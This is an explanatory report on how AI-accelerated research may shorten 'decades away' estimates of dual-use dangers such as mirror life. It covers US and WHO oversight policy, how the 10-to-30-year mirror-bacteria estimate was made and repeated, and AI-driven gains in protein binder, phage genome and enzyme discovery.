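# How AI-accelerated science changes "decades away" estimates in dual-use research

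## Why does it matter to research rules how far off a danger is?

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but its results could also cause serious harm, through misuse or by accident. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives an example from brain science in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). Studies of the nervous system can help doctors prevent and treat Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, but the same knowledge could help someone manipulate how other people think, move or behave.

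*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual-use research as legitimate work whose products people can use "for benevolent or harmful purposes". This covers much of ordinary biology, so regulators concentrate on a narrower class, "dual use research of concern". This is life-science work whose products someone could use, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, farming, the environment or national security.

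Some of the research results that worry governments already exist, but rules for those that don't are based partly on estimates of when they might. For example, scientists have estimated that mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, is 10 to 30 years away. Such estimates assume a certain speed of laboratory work, which AI may be changing.

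### How governments restrict research

WHO divides the tools of research governance into formal ones, such as international law and national legislation, and informal ones, such as funders' requirements, journals' review processes and professional codes. The United States relies heavily on funding conditions, which make up most of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the July replacement for the 2024 policy. Researchers who want federal money must attest in writing whether their project falls into a restricted class. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants at once and go without federal life-science funding for up to five years. Privately funded research is the obvious gap. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to follow suit, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping the most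 dangerous work everywhere would take new legislation.

Funding conditions usually work through institutional review, in which a committee at the university or company examines a project before the funder decides. Institutions do this review because they know best what goes on in their own laboratories, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the preparedness agency within the US health department. Under the 2026 policy, the committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise. Borderline projects that an agency wants to fund then go to a single national review body, which should answer within 90 days where feasible.

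A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of research, usually until researchers or regulators have met stated conditions. The US government imposed something close to one in May 2025, when an executive order suspended federal funding for work that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The 2026 policy keeps that suspension in place until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews.

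Statutes and treaties can cover people and activities that a funder's rules can't. US law controls who may possess or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, and export rules cover what leaves the country. Binding treaties and UN Security Council resolutions prohibit developing or using pathogens and toxins as weapons. A funder can rewrite its grant terms much faster than a hundred governments can agree on a treaty, so governments need much earlier warning of a danger than funders do.

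### What an estimate of distance decides

Most basically, how far off a danger is determines whether anyone reviews the work at all. Since 2012 the US government has asked whether a project "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something harmful, "based on current understanding". Its 2024 policy explains that this means people with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", though they need not be confident. The test excludes experiments whose harmful outcome they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

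The test has no date in it, but how far off a danger is affects how likely a project seems to produce it. A grant pays for a few years of work, and experts who believe a result is thirty years off will usually think the project highly unlikely to produce it, so the project falls outside the rule. If the same experts come to think the result is five years off, their answer can change even though the rule and the proposal have not.

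The U.S. Government's 2026 policy drops the phrase "reasonably anticipated" and applies its definition, word for word, to "has the potential". The new phrase helps determine when a researcher must stop an experiment and report it. But the policy's middle class of research covers work that "could potentially result" in a listed harm, a phrase the policy does not define. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

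Under the new policy, the government will not fund research that "seeks" one of the listed harms, however slim the chance of success, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms among those harms. Because of the word "seeks", a project that openly aims at such a result is ineligible whether the result is five years away or fifty. The estimate still matters for work that might lead to such a result without aiming at it, and dual-use research almost by definition has a different aim.

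The likelihood of harm also determines how strict the rule is. Under the 2026 policy, research with a "substantial risk" of a listed harm gets no federal money, and research that could potentially cause one may get money only after the national body has reviewed it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar levels for the biological data that developers use to train AI models. The lowest level covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. The four levels above it depend on what the data are "reasonably anticipated" to let a model learn, and the controls tighten with each level. Under any system like these, a project can move to a stricter level without changing, simply because the harmful result has become achievable.

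The 2026 policy is presented as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, which makes estimates of how far off a danger is more important. A list of named pathogens applies the same way whatever anyone believes about the future, but a risk-based rule depends on experts' judgment of what is likely, and therefore on how fast they think their field is moving.

Governments can also learn from an estimate that they have time to wait. Many of these estimates come from horizon scanning, in which experts nominate, score and discuss emerging issues. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on biological invasions, explains that the timing indicates how long people have to prepare, whether it is already too late, or whether acting now would be premature. The 38 participants in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020) settled on 20 issues. *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for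 next major biosecurity threat* (2021) reports that they sorted these into issues likely to become prominent within five years, those five to ten years off, and those a decade or more away. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) used a single cutoff of about ten years in its own scan of dual-use issues.

When a list groups dangers by how many years away they are, the last category has no upper limit. A danger twelve years away gets the same label as one forty years away, and a busy ministry can easily read that label as permission to do nothing.

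Waiting is sometimes right, though, because a ban that starts fifteen years before it is needed prevents any good the research would have done in that time. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, warned that the 2026 policy would impede the country's response to infectious disease and future outbreaks by shutting down such broad categories of research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

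### Three meanings of "decades away"

People who call a result "decades away" may mean a calendar date. The Nobel Turing Challenge, for instance, aims to develop, by 2050, AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that progress is "ahead of schedule", though King built Adam, an early robot scientist, and is not a neutral judge. If King is right, researchers are getting through the same work faster than the 2050 date implied.

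They may instead mean an amount of work. "Thirty years" is then shorthand for thirty years' worth of work at today's pace, with today's funding. An estimate of this kind yields no date until someone adds a pace. Let *W* be the work that remains, measured in years at today's pace, and let *s* be the speed-up, meaning how many times faster the work goes with AI than without it. The result arrives after

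*W* / *s* years.

Work that would take 30 years at today's pace takes 15 if the pace doubles and 10 if it triples. If the pace changes, a date based on experts' estimate of the work will be wrong even if the estimate was right. The 15- and 10-year figures apply only if every part of the work speeds up equally. If one step stays slow, the date moves less.

A government that checks its estimates only occasionally can be late to notice that a danger is closer than it expected. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years. Suppose a dangerous result is ten years away at one review, and AI then doubles the pace of research. After four years, laboratories will have done eight years' worth of work. They will finish the rest in one more year, when officials had expected it to take six.

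Finally, "decades away" can stand for a spread of probabilities. A careful expert who estimates 25 years means that year 25 is about the middle of the range, with much later dates possible and a small chance of a much earlier one, called the early tail. The figures below come from an invented forecast with even odds of arrival by year 25.

| Chance that the result arrives | At today's pace | At twice today's pace |
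|---|---|---|
| within 5 years | under 1% | 5% |
| within 10 years | 5% | 35% |
| within 20 years | 35% | 80% |

The right-hand column assumes that laboratories can now do in 10 years what would have taken them 20, so the chance of arrival within any period equals the original forecast's chance for a period twice as long. This makes arrival within ten years seven times as likely, although the shift in the even-odds date, from 25 years to about 12, sounds tolerable.

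For safety, the chance that a danger arrives early matters most. Suppose a rule takes ten years to put in place and officials start now. The rule will be ready whether the danger arrives in year 25 or year 40, and it will be too late only if the danger arrives before year ten. Officials therefore need to know the probability that the danger arrives before then. It could be 5% or 35%, and they can't tell which from a headline figure of "25 years".

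The US test for reviewing research excludes outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely, and a danger arriving much earlier than forecast is such an outcome. This exclusion is sensible for sorting a large number of grant applications, most of them harmless, but it is a poor way to decide when to start preparing a rule that takes years to write.

### Time left, lead time and safety margin

*Time left* is the time from now to the earliest date at which a dangerous result is plausible. Someone has to choose how small a chance still counts as plausible. With a threshold of 5%, the invented forecast gives a time left of ten years at today's pace and five years at double the pace. *Lead time* is the time from deciding on a restriction to having it in force. The *safety margin* is what remains when one takes the second from the first:

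safety margin = time left − lead time.

If the lead time is six years, a ten-year forecast leaves a margin of four years at today's pace. At double the pace, the danger becomes plausible in five years, and the rule arrives a year too late. Larger margins also shrink proportionally faster than the time left, because the lead time stays fixed. With 20 years left and a lead time of six, the margin is 14 years. If the time left is halved, the margin falls to four years, a loss of more than two thirds.

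Faster laboratories do little by themselves to shorten the lead time for new rules. The US National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public two months to comment on a draft laboratory safety policy, and the 2026 policy on high-risk research gives agencies up to 180 days to write their guidance.

In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers which have kept biological weapons from bad actors will erode, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The US policy that followed in July responds to AI mostly through monitoring. It leaves purely computational research outside its prohibitions unless a foreign entity of concern takes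 part, and it creates an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. The policy does not specify what the group would have to see before the rules changed.

WHO holds that good governance is ideally "proactive, not only reactive". Being proactive about a distant danger means deciding when to act, which depends on the time left before the danger arrives minus the lead time needed to put rules in place. AI may be shortening only the time left. If so, should restrictions on dual-use research start sooner, and by how much?

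## How was mirror life judged to be 10 to 30 years away?

Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse both, along with every other molecule that has a handedness. No such organism exists. Existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and the molecules would have to flip together. People would therefore have to build it in a laboratory.

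Scientists who discuss the danger mostly mean mirror bacteria, since mirror plants and animals would be far harder to make. Chemists already make single mirror molecules, partly in the hope of longer-lasting medicines, but these molecules cannot reproduce. WHO, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), calls them "not a focus of concern".

### The warning of December 2024

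People worried about mirror life for decades without studying the risk closely. In *Opening remarks* at a workshop on mirror life, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that such life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life, and that anyone hoping to make it should consider this before starting.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) still funded early work, awarding nearly $4 million to two universities in 2019 for research towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that by 2024 many of the researchers involved in an NSF meeting on making mirror cells had turned against the idea. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, stopped working on a mirror cell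 after studying the risks, according to the news site Common Dreams.

In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. A 299-page technical report accompanied it, according to The New York Times (2024).

They argue that the immune systems of people, animals and perhaps plants might barely react to a mirror bacterium that got inside them. Much of an immune system detects bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and a receptor that fits one shape will often not bind to its mirror image. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many other predators would probably leave it alone, so it might also spread through the environment like an invasive species.

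In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, the manuscript version of their paper, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, which is a weaker claim than predicting them. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say that most of them doubted the danger at first.

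They also concluded that no safeguard would make it safe enough to create mirror bacteria. Laboratories have accidents, and a later user could remove any built-in protections. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the world's crops and wildlife. The benefits looked small by comparison, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror organisms. The authors therefore recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it.

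### Who made the estimate, and how

The *Science* paper describes the capability to create mirror life as "likely at least a decade away" and says it would require "large investments and major technical advances". This estimate is only a lower limit, and it refers to when somebody could make a mirror organism, whether or not anybody tries.

The paper does not give the figure of 30 years. Two of its authors wrote in a spring 2025 essay for the health-policy site Think Global Health that the *Science* analysis had argued that mirror bacteria could be built "within the next 10 to 30 years".

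In April 2025, members of the group explained the range in a briefing. Their slides, the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), put mirror bacteria 15 to 30 years away "by default", and more than 10 years away if someone mounted an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. They described these timelines as "highly uncertain". The 10 in "10 to 30 years" assumes this heavy spending, a condition people omit when they quote only the range.

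The effort described on the slides would cost 125 to 250 times as much as the two American grants of 2019, a large sum for this field, but accounts of the cost disagree. According to the Congressional Research Service's reading of the technical report, making mirror life *within* a decade would require an effort like the Human Genome Project, which took some 13 years and cost almost $3.8 billion. The slides also compare the work to the Human Genome Project, but they give a cost of roughly a quarter of that or less, and still a timeline of more than ten years.

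Whether more money would shorten the timeline matters to anyone planning a rule. Ten years is close to a true minimum if even a billion-dollar programme would need longer than that. But if a large enough programme could finish sooner, "at least a decade" is partly a guess about what people will fund.

The group based its estimate on judgment, not a formula, after studying the question at length. Its members had expertise in fields from synthetic biology to ecology, and some had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, told Marshall (2025), in *The story of mirror life*, that estimates ran from 10 to 50 years, depending on how many parts of the work turned out to be hard. "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" he said. Neither the paper nor the slides attach probabilities to any date, so a reader cannot tell whether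 the authors thought arrival within ten years had a 1% chance or a 15% chance.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist, signed the paper but disagrees with its date. "It's less than a year," he said in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (*Harvard Magazine*, May–June 2025). As a forecast of a finished organism, this was wrong, since mirror life still does not exist about eighteen months later. But Church went on to talk about when someone with bad intentions could *start*, using published work, and a forecast of that is hard to check. Either way, his view was far from the "at least a decade" that all 38 signed. The group could agree on that wording, but it doesn't show how widely their views differed.

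### A range that moves with the calendar

Ten to 30 years from 2024 means 2034 to 2054, but writers have kept using the same numbers as time has passed. In February 2026, fourteen months after the *Science* paper, WHO wrote that the capacity to create mirror life was "likely to be at least a decade away" and would need "large investments and major technical advances". In November 2026 RAND, an American policy research institute, published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Glickstein and colleagues, 2026). RAND's summary says that scientists might be able to develop mirror life "in the next ten to 30 years", which means 2036 to 2056 if counted from 2026.

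| Source | Date | Estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues | December 2024 | at least a decade | 2034 or later |
| Marshall | February 2025 | 10 to 50 years | 2035 to 2075 |
| National Academies slides | April 2025 | 10 to 30 years | 2035 to 2055 |
| WHO | February 2026 | at least a decade | 2036 or later |
| Kalra and colleagues | November 2026 | 10 to 30 years | 2036 to 2056 |

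If the estimated number of years remaining hasn't changed after two years, the predicted date has moved two years later. That could be justified if forecasters had reassessed the work and found it harder than they had thought, but none of these sources reports such a finding.

Another possibility, which has some support, is that research stood still. The Think Global Health essay expressed the belief that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that in early 2026 members of the group still knew of nobody pursuing it. If "10 to 30 years" measures the amount of work remaining, the estimate stays the same while nobody is doing that work.

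Research in neighbouring fields has continued, and the *Science* paper did not call for it to stop. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that well-intentioned research, left to its default course, would probably lead to mirror life eventually. BBC Science Focus gives the estimate as "another 10–30 years", then reports a warning from the end of 2025 that other kinds of bioscience might inadvertently open the door to mirror life "in the near future", without reconciling the two.

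Most likely, people have been copying the number. WHO's wording follows the 2024 sentence almost exactly. WHO writes "it is estimated" without naming who made the estimate, but the only studies of mirror life that its document cites are the *Science* paper and the technical report. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from volunteers, also gives "at least a decade", and the first item on its reading list is the 2024 technical report. Matthew Nicotra, who helped write RAND's November guide, was one of the 38. The range therefore looks much more like one team's repeated judgment than the agreement of several independent teams. A minister's adviser who found it in several respectable places might not realize this.

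The estimate also lost its hedges as others repeated it. The paper's wording was "likely at least a decade away". The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), a press release issued the same day, dropped the "likely". The New York Times wrote that scientists "will" be able to make a mirror microbe within a few decades.

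The two-year difference hardly matters at the far end of so rough a range, but it matters more at the near end, which governments need for planning. In December 2026, an official who counts from the 2024 estimate would put the early end of the range about eight years away, while one who relies on RAND's summary would put it ten years away. If new documents keep repeating the figure without its original date, an official who consults only the newest one will always think the early end is ten years away. Anyone who repeats the figure could prevent this by saying when the original group made the estimate.

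### Do the estimates allow for AI?

The main text of the 2024 paper does not mention AI, and neither do the April 2025 slides. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service said that advances in AI might help reduce the technical hurdles, but it did not adjust any dates.

James Smith directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that members of the group founded to support discussion of the risk. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Smith said that most synthetic biologists working on the subject would answer "10 to 30 years". Smith did not think this was "really pricing in" the potential for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the pace of science as a whole, but offered no corrected figure and said it was hard to be confident in any estimate. As head of the fund, Smith has some reason to stress the risk's urgency, but is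 also one of the 38 and so is well placed to know what the estimate left out.

The most recent evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, reports that experts expect AI may overcome current hurdles. It also cites a caution from a National Academies workshop that today's AI models are limited in what they can predict about mirror molecules, because biological models learn from data and there is little data on these molecules. The review concludes that AI "may accelerate the pace of progress", but it doesn't say by how much and keeps to the loose phrase "within decades".

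The shortage of data is a good reason to doubt that AI has already brought mirror life much closer. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, and weaker still about the 2050s, because it is a limitation of the models of 2025 and 2026.

"10 to 30 years" is best read as an estimate of how much work remains, measured at roughly the pace of research in the mid-2020s. It does not explicitly account for AI, and it does not clearly account for changes that would push the date back, such as researchers abandoning the goal and funders refusing to support it. None of these sources gives an estimate that accounts for both AI and these possible delays.

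### Doubts about feasibility and danger

Some scientists think even 30 years is too short an estimate. Markus Schmidt of Biofaction, a research and communication company in Vienna, told Marshall that "we are very, very far away" from a mirror bacterium and that biology has far more pressing problems. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) collects answers from several researchers. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, called the step from existing chemistry to a living mirror organism "an enormous leap". Another respondent took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making mirror life.

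Adamala and colleagues, who issued the warning, accept most of this. They write that creating a mirror organism would be a far more complex feat of biological engineering than any yet accomplished. The two sides largely agree about where the science stands but differ about how quickly it could move. The lack of anything close to a mirror organism today is decent evidence that one will not arrive next year, but weaker evidence that one will not arrive by 2040.

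Speakers discussed these disagreements most fully at a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025, which had 26 presentations. Smith's fund had asked for the workshop, but the National Academies' own committee planned it. The National Academies' published record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists points made by individual speakers and says they do not represent a consensus.

Nicholas Adams, one of the committee's two chairs, said that natural barriers may limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. If he is right, mirror life might never arrive, and "30 years" would be misleading as an outer limit. But a possible barrier changes the early end of a forecast less than one might expect. Suppose a forecaster gives a result a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years if no natural barrier prevents it, then decides there is an even chance that one does. The overall chance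 falls to 5%, but a government might still want to prepare if the result would be harmful enough.

Other speakers questioned the danger itself. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat is lacking, and that views vary on how mirror cells would fare in natural environments. Lynn Rothschild and Adams warned of survivorship bias, because biologists know most about organisms that survived, while the fossil record is full of ones that failed. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk. James Wagstaff wanted a research agenda to narrow the disagreement between experts. Smith and others argued for agreeing in advance on points at which work should stop.

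Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University had made a similar point to Marshall earlier that year: "Maybe they just die when they're in the environment." Szostak conceded the first mirror bacterium would probably be "quite crippled", but thought a team skilled enough to make one could probably make a hardier one. Vogel also argued that biological weapons have proved very difficult to make, even for states with ample resources.

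These doubts about danger matter for deciding whether to restrict the research, but they don't help estimate when it could succeed. The evidence on both questions is thin, and better evidence on one will not necessarily help with the other. For example, immunologists could become much surer of how a body would respond to mirror bacteria without learning anything about how soon someone could create them.

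### What people have built on the estimate

The scientists who issued the warning wrote that mirror life was at least a decade away and that "we thus have an opportunity to consider and preempt risks before they are realized". WHO calls this "a window of opportunity". The Think Global Health essay contrasts it with the damage to the ozone layer, where governments acted only after the harm had begun, and calls time before a threat appears a rare "luxury". Adamala said "We have time for the conversation", in a remark that Common Dreams quotes from the Guardian.

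Filippa Lentzos of King's College London gave Marshall a different reason to begin talks early. Scientists usually consult the public when a technology is nearly ready for sale, by which time people have built careers on it and investors have put in money. "Nothing's going to change, whatever people say," Lentzos said of talks held that late. Her argument applied to mirror life in 2025 whether the organism was 10 years away or 50, because few people yet had much to lose.

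According to the Congressional Research Service, some researchers thought it unwise to raise the alarm so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or dangerous. The service also told Congress that a moratorium would allow time for debate but could hold back research, and that scientists might move abroad if other countries did not adopt one too. Church objects that only "the good guys" sign up to a moratorium. Church told Harvard Magazine that earlier American limits on research had backfired by driving the work into private companies, and would rather have governments track what laboratories buy and make.

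So far, supporters of early limits have had more success. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO has called for a moratorium. The US National Science Foundation was funding such work in 2019, but the US government now refuses to fund any project to create a mirror organism.

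These steps were easier to take than most restrictions on research would be. The scientists who once wanted to make mirror life had largely given up the goal, industry had little stake in it, and the limits did not apply to work on mirror molecules. A mistaken estimate would therefore do little harm if it led funders to act too soon, but it could do far more if it led governments to work slowly on binding law, which takes longer to write.

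The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked its forecasters whether any major international non-governmental funder will have adopted specific policies to restrict or oversee mirror biology research by 31 December 2030. It has also asked whether government agencies in the United States, the European Union or Britain will have brought the field under dual-use oversight by then. The American policy of July 2026 has already done this in part. By the deadline, six of the ten years at the low end of the original estimate will have passed.

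## What has AI changed in protein and genome design?

The scientists who estimated that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away did not explicitly account for AI. Correcting such an estimate requires some idea of how much faster biological research has become. Protein design is a good place to look because researchers there have long counted how many of their attempts work.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry oxygen or digest food. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply. Finding the shape by experiment is much harder and has often taken months or years for a single protein.

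Predicting a protein's shape means working out how a chain of amino acids will fold, using only their order. Design starts from a job, such as sticking to a molecule that causes inflammation, and looks for a chain whose shape can do it. A design problem may have many answers or none, whereas a prediction has one right answer, the shape the protein takes in nature. Even for a chain of just 100 amino acids, there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible candidates.

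### AlphaFold in 2020

By 2020, biologists had been trying to predict protein shapes for about 50 years. Since 1994 they had measured progress in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and give competitors only the order of the amino acids. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the experimental shape, and regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

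Scores in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures, barely improved for years. In 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins was still only around 40 out of 100. The AI company DeepMind entered a program called AlphaFold in 2018 and scored just under 60. In November 2020, AlphaFold's second version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who was then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

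This famous case shows that a field can look stuck four years before a breakthrough, since nobody could have predicted the 2020 result from the 2016 scores. A single case can't show how often experts are wrong by decades.

AlphaFold replaced months of work to find a protein's shape with a calculation that takes minutes or hours. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had found through slow experiments and deposited in a public database since 1971. A protein's shape also gives only partial evidence of what the protein does in a living cell.

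AlphaFold also did just one job. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wants AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to take over time-consuming analysis and coordination throughout a laboratory's work.

### How many designs it takes to find one that works

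Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so designers often try to make a small new protein, called a binder, that sticks to a chosen target. Success is easy to measure because a laboratory can make the designs and count how many stick.

The largest improvement came in 2023, when David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported that about 19% of the binders it designed with a new AI program worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of its earlier, physics-based software on the same targets. Someone who used to test about 500 designs to find one binder could now expect to test about five.

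In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported tests of proteins that Claude had designed to bind 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 of the designs. Of these, 354 bound their target, including at least one for each of 14 targets.

| Designs | Share that bound | Tests per binder |
|---|---|---|
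| Baker's laboratory, older software | about 0.2% | about 500 |
| Baker's laboratory, 2023 | 19% | about 5 |
| Typical today, according to Anthropic | 10–15% | 7 to 10 |
| Claude, all designs | 27% | about 4 |
| Claude, working on one target at a time | 35% | about 3 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because some targets are much harder than others, which is probably why the typical rate today is lower than the 2023 figure. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the target. In one set of tests, 40% of its designs bound to the protein RBX1, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an open competition on the same protein.

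At the older software's success rate, 1,320 tests would have yielded two or three binders instead of 354. Most of that gain dates from 2023, and little more is possible because about one test in four already yields a binder. Even perfect designs could cut the number of tests only by a factor of about four. Any further large gain in speed would have to come from another part of the work.

Claude designed the binders in 24 to 48 hours. According to Anthropic, the same job has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The laboratory tests still took weeks. A higher success rate mainly saves money and repeat attempts. It doesn't shorten the tests much, because a laboratory that tests designs in batches needs about as long for 30 as for 10.

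Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design*, guesses that the tests cost more than $100,000, or about $300 or more per binder. Horsman also points out that Claude ran specialist programs that protein designers already use every day, and had learned no new physics of proteins. It followed a very long set of written instructions on how to conduct a protein design project. In Horsman's view, the main change is that a non-expert can now run such a project by typing requests in ordinary language. If that is right, the number of people able to do the work may grow faster than the speed at which each of them does it. A forecast based on the number of expert groups would miss that growth.

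In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, the biologist Wilke (2026) does not conclude that it has, but quotes Adaptyv's remark that laboratories could produce 95% of Claude's designs as actual proteins. Adaptyv wrote that this alone would have been an impressive headline three years earlier.

A binder is still a long way from a medicine. Anthropic calls binder design "just the first step" and adds that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

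In the company's second experiment, Claude processed two sets of raw measurement data on chemical samples at once, taking 23 minutes for one and 19 for the other. A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour per sample. The contract laboratory that made the measurements had delivered its report four days after it began, largely because samples wait in a queue. Any quoted speed-up therefore needs a stated baseline, since Claude was perhaps two or three times as fast as a chemist at work but more than 200 times as fast as the laboratory's usual turnaround.

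### Viruses that infect only bacteria

A genome, the complete DNA of an organism or virus, contains many genes that have to work together, whereas a binder is a single small protein. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* notes that a single mutation is often enough to make a genome useless.

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, announced the first working genomes designed by AI. The genomes were for bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The team hoped to find new treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. They used AI models called Evo, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and used ΦX174, a natural phage that infects *E. coli*, as the template.

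The models generated about 700,000 versions of the virus, according to Stewart's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence*, which cites the New York Times. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (2026) reports that the researchers built only the most promising, nearly 300, of which 16 worked. That is about one in 19, a much lower rate than for binders but a high one for a viral genome, which is easily broken. The 16 could kill *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to ΦX174.

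AI sped up the writing of candidate genomes and helped narrow 700,000 of them to 300. People still had to make those 300 and test them in bacteria. Ball's *AI is designing viruses* explains that this was practical only because such genomes are small enough for chemists to make from scratch.

It is hard to tell from the count of 16 how much AI contributed. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on papers before journals publish them, praised the laboratory work but criticised the lack of a baseline. Some variants of a natural virus will work however people choose them. Nobody can tell whether AI raised the success rate twofold or a thousandfold until someone builds a few hundred variants by a simpler method and counts how many work.

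The new viruses are also more than 90% similar to existing ones, Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* (2026). Their template was the best-studied of some 13,000 known types of phage, according to Asimov Press.

*Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues), eleven months after the first announcement, and it drew a second round of attention. About four weeks later, Guerra (2026) called for layered defences before AI-enabled biological weapons become a demonstrated capability, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists opinion article titled *Newly created viruses are a warning*. Guerra was probably responding to the same phages. Someone who follows only the headlines could easily count the 2025 announcement, the 2026 paper and the Bulletin's warning as three advances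 and conclude that the field is moving faster than it is.

*AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown by experiment that it worked. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University still want new oversight now. They argue, as quoted by Kovac, that "the question is no longer whether generative viral genome design will exist" but whether society can oversee it well enough to gain the benefits and prevent serious harm.

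### An enzyme with no known function

AI can also search for things that already exist in nature. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found a previously undescribed group of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The genes for these enzymes are in the DNA of phages (viruses that infect bacteria), next to a run of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

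*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers set about 950 agents to work on a huge DNA database. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives a more exact account. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input after the first instructions. The database held 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, from which the agents picked out about 200,000 of the kind of enzyme they were looking for. They wrote 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came from a side investigation, in which one agent noticed repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme.

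Nobody can put a number on the speed-up because no human team has done the same search, but people could not have read that much material in a day. The laboratory work that followed went at a more ordinary pace. Anthropic's scientists showed that cells copy the repeats into a set of short molecules of RNA, a close relative of DNA. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Constantin reports that they think it is worth pursuing because only a handful of known systems share its features, and all of those can cut, copy or paste DNA.

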